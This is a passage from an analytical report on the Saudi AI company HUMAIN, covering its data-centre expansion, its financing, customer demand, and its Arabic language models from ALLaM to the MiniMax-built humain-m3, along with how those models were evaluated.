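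The Nvidia expansion, of up to 84 megawatts, is smaller and nearer-term. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) divides it into 14 megawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and 70 megawatts of the newer Vera Rubin generation. The 70 megawatts still depended on final agreements. HUMAIN did not specify whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets or are additional.

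AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN plan to add up to 250 megawatts through their joint venture, starting in the second half of 2027, according to *AMD-based AI system goes live in Saudia Arabia* (Gibson, 2026). Together AI, an American company that rents out computing power and runs open models, announced another 250-megawatt data centre with HUMAIN the same week.

The projects in the table and the Al Moammar contract total 1,034 megawatts, excluding the 6-gigawatt campus and the AMD system already running. Some of this capacity is surely counted twice, because Nvidia's chips have to be housed in a data centre. The 500-megawatt site HUMAIN announced with xAI in November 2025 would bring the total to about 1.5 gigawatts, and the AMD venture hopes to grow to 1 gigawatt by 2030. HUMAIN could get near 1.9 gigawatts if nearly all of this went to plan. To reach 3 gigawatts, it would almost certainly also need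 a large part of Al-Saad's first two plots.

### Who pays

Aramco's purchase of its 49% stake in HUMAIN in November 2026 brought in new money. According to Abdel Azim, Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. At Amin's price, the cash would pay for about 225 megawatts of data centre capacity, excluding chips.

A week later HUMAIN signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra). Infra is a state lender chaired by the economy minister (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). The smaller loan is the $293 million for GPUs. The larger, up to $373 million, pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt of data centres.

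The loans grew out of a non-binding framework from January 2026, under which Infra would lend up to $1.2 billion towards 250 megawatts. HUMAIN has signed for more than half the money, but the GPU loan covers only a tenth of the megawatts. Infra and HUMAIN have not disclosed the interest rate or how much HUMAIN has drawn.

Nexithon Technologies sees the larger loan as more revealing, because Saudi Arabia is paying for a 1-gigawatt grid connection before it has the tenants. There is a good argument for that order, since a substation can take longer to arrive than servers and a data centre earns nothing without electricity. But if customers come slowly, the state will own expensive equipment that few are using. The loan also seems somewhat at odds with Amin's remark to Martin that he was "not worried about grid capacity", though he may have been confident because someone else had agreed to finance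 it.

Foreign money is scarcer. Amin said the American investment firm Blackstone had committed $3 billion. This is probably the $3 billion for the initial campus that AirTrunk, a data centre developer Blackstone owns, has agreed to build with HUMAIN. According to Hancock, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that HUMAIN also wanted to raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data centre fund.

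Amin's goal is for shareholders to provide 30% of HUMAIN's financing and third parties 70%. He said he was "not there yet" but getting close. The third parties' share of the cost of 3 gigawatts, excluding chips, would be $23 billion to $25 billion. Aramco's cash, Blackstone's commitment, the Infra loans and the proposed fund would total less than $9 billion, even if HUMAIN raised the whole fund. That total excludes PIF's contributions, which are shareholder money, as is Aramco's cash. Infra may count as a third party in HUMAIN's accounts, but it is lending Saudi public money.

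HUMAIN also invested $3 billion, more than Aramco's entire cash contribution, in xAI before SpaceX absorbed that company. Martin counts this as an early win because SpaceX later listed its shares. In May 2025 Amin planned to launch a $10 billion venture fund that summer. By September 2026 he said it might launch by the end of the year and be larger, and he had added a separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, for AI companies in Saudi Arabia. These investments may attract customers, but they use capital that could otherwise go to data centres.

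*HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) reports that PIF has been pressing the companies it created to rely less on state funding "amid a cash squeeze and falling returns". Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list HUMAIN's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he began hiring a team to prepare for the listing.

Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would bring permanent capital and audited accounts, which would make HUMAIN's debt cheaper. He worried about "sequencing". A listing in 2029 would come in the middle of construction, with most of HUMAIN's spending still ahead, so public investors would have to value the company mainly on data centres it hadn't built. If HUMAIN waited until the data centres were full, the listing would come too late to pay for them.

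### Whether the customers exist

Amin answers doubts about demand by saying that HUMAIN sells its capacity before deploying it. He told Semafor in August 2025 that the company had sold all the capacity in its existing data centres and those under construction, and he made much the same claim to Martin a year later. He also said HUMAIN was pacing construction to match signed customers, because lenders first ask who will buy the computing power. Infra's published rules likewise require developers to have at least half their capacity under contract or in "advanced negotiation" when the financing closes.

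The claim is believable, since AI companies everywhere are short of computing power. But it is weak evidence for the 3-gigawatt target, because a company that builds only what it has already sold will always be sold out, however little it builds.

The cloud company Nebius would take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, half of the first stage, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes the agreement as a "preliminary framework". The unnamed American customer in the Nvidia plan would take another 50 megawatts, subject to the final agreements.

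Two bigger partners have taken Saudi money. HUMAIN invested in xAI, and Aramco's venture arm led an $800 million funding round for Together AI in July 2026, about a month before the data centre deal (Middle East AI News, 2026). Both companies have customers of their own, so the demand is real. But when the seller's owners help to finance the buyer, the sale is weaker evidence of what an independent customer would pay. Aramco also plans to use HUMAIN's services, and HUMAIN can use some of its own capacity to run its Arabic models.

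The revenue target for the Together AI project looks very optimistic. MENA Startup Digest's *Together AI and HUMAIN Partner on 250MW Saudi Data Centre* (2026) puts it at more than $5 billion in gross annualised revenue in the first year of operation. That is $20 million a megawatt, about the planned cost of the building and chips together in AMD's deal. If the partners met the target, their revenue would match the cost of the whole project in roughly a year, before paying for electricity and staff.

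Only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia in August 2025, according to Semafor. This suits the plan to export computing. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson warned that Saudi Arabia could repeat China's boom, in which nearly 80% of computing power went unused, unless it attracted the talent and software to develop its own AI applications. Foreign demand partly reduces that risk, because HUMAIN doesn't need many Saudi applications as long as foreigners keep buying. But foreign customers can take their work to another country if prices fall or the Gulf looks unsafe.

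The US-Iran war showed that this second risk was real. Iran lies across the Gulf from Dammam, and the March 2026 drone strikes on AWS in the UAE showed that Gulf data centres could be hit. HUMAIN told Bloomberg in September that its timeline was still on track, according to Hancock. This can only refer to the 2030 and 2034 targets, since the company had already missed the date for its first 50 megawatts with AMD. The new agreements with Nebius, Together AI and Nvidia suggest that the war hasn't driven partners away. But most are preliminary or leave the main spending until 2027, so the partners could still change their minds.

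Amin's policy of waiting for customers would limit the damage if they did. But he told Martin it had one exception: "If I get asked by His Royal Highness to accelerate, I will absolutely accelerate."

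## Arabic language models, from ALLaM to models bought in

Most of HUMAIN's computing customers are foreign, but it aims its own language models mainly at Arabic speakers. HUMAIN began with SDAIA's ALLaM to meet PIF's launch promise of a leading multimodal Arabic model. In September 2026 it introduced a much larger model that the Chinese company MiniMax had built for it.

### Why Arabic is hard

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and far less of it exists in Arabic than in English. SDAIA's researchers had about 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable English but only 270 billion of original Arabic, according to *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024).

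Arabic also varies by setting and region. News and official documents are in Modern Standard Arabic, but people chat in regional dialects with their own vocabulary and grammar, and some type Arabic in Latin letters and digits. A single Arabic word can translate to a whole English clause, such as *wasayaktubunaha*, "and they will write it". *BALSAM*, a 2025 benchmark for Arabic models, lists scarce data, dialects and complex word forms among the reasons that models do worse in Arabic.

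Arabic word forms cause a problem for models built on English. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and splits any word it lacks into smaller pieces. Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 often split Arabic words into single letters or even smaller units. It therefore needed more steps to write an Arabic sentence and could read less Arabic text at once. Training also cost more, because the same text took up more tokens.

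### How SDAIA built ALLaM

SDAIA's team first adapted Llama 2. The team built an Arabic vocabulary and added the tokens that Llama 2 lacked. Each new token needed a set of numbers to represent it inside the model. To set these numbers, the team split the token into pieces that Llama 2 already knew and averaged the pieces' numbers. The model learned Arabic much faster from these starting values than from random ones.

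The team then continued Llama 2's training on a mixture of 55% English and 45% Arabic. The mixture included so much English because a model trained only on a new language tends to forget the old one. Half of the Arabic was machine-translated from English, which made training more stable and helped the model retain its English. The team also wanted ALLaM to reflect Arab culture, but translated English books and web pages probably did little for that.

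The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions went through 1.2 trillion tokens of this mixture, and the 70-billion version through half as much. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, on 4 trillion tokens of English followed by the same 1.2 trillion mixed tokens. It beat the adapted model of the same size on tests in both languages. But it was also trained on more data, 5.2 trillion tokens compared with the adapted model's 3.2 trillion (counting Llama 2's original training), so the result doesn't prove that starting from scratch is better.

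ALLaM's results were strong for 2024. On ArabicMMLU, a set of school exam questions, the largest ALLaM model scored 75.9%, compared with 40.8% for the Llama 2 model of the same size and 62.4% for Jais, a smaller Emirati model. ALLaM led Meta's next model, Llama 3, by only two points on a test translated into Arabic and trailed it by three on the English original. Human graders who compared several models' conversations in Arabic ranked the 13-billion-parameter ALLaM second, behind OpenAI's GPT-4.

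### ALLaM 34B and HUMAIN Chat

SDAIA had tried ALLaM as a chat app in May 2023 and later offered versions through IBM and Microsoft. HUMAIN formally took over the ALLaM name and project at its launch in May 2025 but kept working with SDAIA, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. Some of the researchers moved too. *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) is by a six-person HUMAIN team, three of whom had worked on SDAIA's ALLaM paper.

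On 25 August 2025 HUMAIN released HUMAIN Chat, a chat service like ChatGPT, on the web and on phones. It opened first in Saudi Arabia, with web search and speech input in several dialects. It ran on ALLaM 34B, a model with 34 billion parameters. HUMAIN says on its website, in *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI*, that it trained the model on more than 500 billion tokens of Arabic text. SDAIA had trained the earlier models on 540 billion Arabic tokens, half of them translated, so the new model may have learned from much the same collection.

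In the headline of its launch statement, HUMAIN (2025) called ALLaM 34B the world's most advanced "Arabic-first" model, but in the body it claimed only that the model was the most advanced Arabic one "built in the Arab world". That narrower claim excludes American and Chinese models, many of which also handle Arabic. HUMAIN attributed the ranking to a test by Cohere, a Canadian AI company that later became its partner.

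HUMAIN says it runs the service entirely on its own equipment in Saudi Arabia and complies with the kingdom's personal data law. This keeps conversations away from foreign cloud companies but gives users less protection from the Saudi state, which owns HUMAIN and writes the law.

Much less is known about what HUMAIN Chat will and won't discuss. HUMAIN promised "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance" and said more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators had helped refine the model, but its statement doesn't list forbidden topics. In the last stage of training earlier versions, according to SDAIA's paper, the team showed the model pairs of better and worse answers to questions on subjects including religion, illegal activities and human rights. The paper doesn't explain which answers on human rights the team counted as better.

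### An outside test of the chat service

*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) tested HUMAIN Chat with 23 prompts, each submitted five times. The AI models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the 115 answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, safety, instruction-following and, where relevant, use of the right dialect.

| Category | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Mixed Arabic and English, or Arabic in Latin letters | 4.92 |
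| Writing letters and essays | 4.92 |
| Factual knowledge | 4.77 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 4.74 |
| Reasoning | 4.64 |
| Safety | 4.54 |
| Dialects | 4.21 |
| Three kinds of attempt to trick the model | 4.20 each |

The dialect score of 4.21 is doubtful, because Nacar's separate averages for the five dialects run from 2.73 for Levantine to about 3.8 for Egyptian and two Saudi dialects, and no average of those can reach 4.21. ALLaM also got perfect marks for dialect use in the three best dialects, yet it often answered a question in Najdi, the dialect of Riyadh, with a weather report in English. Nacar's examples are more informative than the scores, and show that ALLaM usually understood a dialect but replied in formal Arabic.

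HUMAIN had released neither the model's weights nor a way for outside programs to call it, so Nacar could test only the finished service. The scores therefore cover ALLaM together with its web search and any instructions or filters HUMAIN had added. Nacar also couldn't control the randomness of the answers, and outsiders can't tell whether HUMAIN has changed the model since.

Nacar had people check some of the AI judges' grades, and says the checkers mostly agreed with them, but gives no figures. The test included no other model, so although a score of 4.7 shows that the judges rated ALLaM's answers highly, they might have rated ChatGPT's just as highly.

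### Amin turns to open models

By September 2026 Amin described ALLaM almost as a training exercise. He told Martin that it "did relatively well" and taught his team how such models work. But HUMAIN had used about 4,000 GPUs to create it, he said, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands. (SDAIA had at most 1,024 for the 2024 models, so Amin was probably thinking of the 34-billion-parameter version.) He said a leading model needed more computing power and more experienced researchers. HUMAIN is buying far more than 4,000 GPUs, but it sells that capacity to customers.

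His short-term answer was open-weight models, which HUMAIN could run and adapt on its own machines. He wanted HUMAIN to be a marketplace for them, "a Switzerland for open models". This was quite a change from the strategy described in MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Unveils Execution-First AI Model And National OS Ambitions*, which was for HUMAIN to build its own frontier models and rely less on open-source ones.

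A US export-control order had given him a good argument. Because of it, Anthropic suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, and foreign customers did not regain access until July. Nobody can switch off a copy of an open-weight model in a Saudi data centre in that way.

On 3 September HUMAIN announced humain-m3, its largest Arabic model. HUMAIN says in the announcement, carried by GDN Online, that it commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. MiniMax started from its own M3, released three months earlier, and trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of original Arabic, nearly four times as much as SDAIA had. The model has 428 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests.

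HUMAIN offered humain-m3 to developers as a research preview before its safety training was complete, and aimed to publish the weights in October, once that training had finished.

HUMAIN also made agreements with three Western developers:

- Reflection AI, an American company, is helping HUMAIN's staff improve ALLaM. Amin still hopes to make it a frontier model.
- Mistral, from France, plans to develop models with HUMAIN that are strong in Arabic, starting with work on cybersecurity and voice. Mistral (2026) values the collaboration at "hundreds of millions of Euros" but doesn't break the sum down.
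- Cohere will work with HUMAIN on models for the kingdom, and HUMAIN will set aside at least 50 megawatts for it, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*.

### Is humain-m3 one of the world's best?

On seven public Arabic tests, humain-m3 averaged 89.37%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 87.34% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 87.30%. These are HUMAIN's figures, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026). The model came first on five of the seven tests and scored nine points higher than the original M3, evidently because of the extra Arabic training.

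A lead of two points over the American models is less convincing. The questions in public tests circulate online, so they can end up in a model's training data along with the answers. Hugging Face's *ABBL*, another Arabic benchmark, warns that this makes public tests unreliable, and a trillion tokens of Arabic text could easily include some of the questions. A lead on a test with hidden questions, such as *BALSAM*, would be better evidence.

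*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) compared leading models on seven public tests in December 2025, before humain-m3 existed. LLM-X came first; its maker, Arabic.AI, helped produce the ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3 was the best open-weight model. Open models made specifically for Arabic did worse than general ones, but the newest of them dated from October 2024, so the ranking can't have included the small ALLaM that SDAIA published in early 2025, or ALLaM 34B, whose weights weren't public. In June 2026 the Stanford group behind the ranking corrected an error that had removed the reading passages from some questions, which changed a few scores slightly.

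On the available evidence, HUMAIN now offers one of the strongest Arabic models in the world. That fulfils much of what PIF promised in May 2025, although a Chinese company did the work. The "multimodal" part of the promise is harder to judge. MiniMax's M3 accepts images and video, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, but HUMAIN's published results cover only language and reasoning.

### What "sovereign" means here

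HUMAIN calls its models sovereign, but it can hardly mean that Saudis made them. Mistral's announcement defines sovereign AI as AI that keeps "data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". By that definition, the developer's nationality doesn't matter. Amin similarly told Martin that open-weight models gave HUMAIN an answer "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". With several suppliers in its marketplace, HUMAIN could switch if one became a problem.

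Many governments have reached the same conclusion. The Center for a New American Security counted 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to Wallstreetcn. The number that train an open-weight model on local material had more than doubled since the end of 2024.

The argument holds for the risk of being cut off, because HUMAIN can keep running humain-m3 whatever Beijing or Washington decides about future models. But it depends on others for improvements. If MiniMax stops publishing its weights, HUMAIN will have an ageing model and a team that didn't do the main training. HUMAIN also plans to release the weights under MiniMax's community licence, so anyone who builds on the Saudi model will be bound by a Chinese company's terms.

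Published weights also reveal little about what a model learned from. HUMAIN can test humain-m3's answers on Islam or Chinese politics and retrain the model to change those it dislikes, but it can't recover the original training text from the parameters.

The choice of MiniMax is awkward for HUMAIN's relations with Washington, where critics of the chip sales already worry about China. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) treats the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partners. Using a Chinese open-weight model doesn't by itself give China access to American chips. But as a Chinese company, MiniMax would have needed a US licence to train humain-m3 on HUMAIN's Nvidia hardware, even in Riyadh. HUMAIN didn't say in its announcement where the model was trained.

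### Applications and evidence of use

HUMAIN's main product for companies and government bodies is HUMAIN One, workplace software that gives staff access to AI models. Developers get models through a separate service, HUMAIN Node. The company also sells Horizon laptops that use ALLaM, and in September 2026 it added "AI in a Box" for businesses in oil and gas, finance and manufacturing, according to CairoScene's *KSA’s HUMAIN Unveils ‘AI in a Box’ and AI-Native OS* (2026).

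In November Amin announced a further rollout for December 2026, including what he presented as the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). The model would be seven times the size of humain-m3, though size alone is a poor guide to quality. HUMAIN also said it would own its "entire stack", built and operated in the kingdom, which can't be literally true while it buys its chips from Nvidia and AMD. HUMAIN+, due in 2027, is a programme to teach students, employees and executives to use AI.

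There is little public evidence of how much the models are used, and it mostly concerns where they run. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform* lists four models that organisations run or plan to run on Saudi infrastructure. ALLaM, the only Saudi model of the four, is used in HUMAIN Chat and the laptops. xAI's Grok has been available across the country through HUMAIN One since November 2025, under a framework agreement covering government and business, but the agreement doesn't show how many people have used it. Cohere's model is due by the end of 2027.

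The fourth is DeepSeek, a Chinese model that Aramco uses to raise production and predict when equipment will fail. It has the clearest industrial use of the four. Aramco Digital was running it in Dammam three months before HUMAIN was founded.
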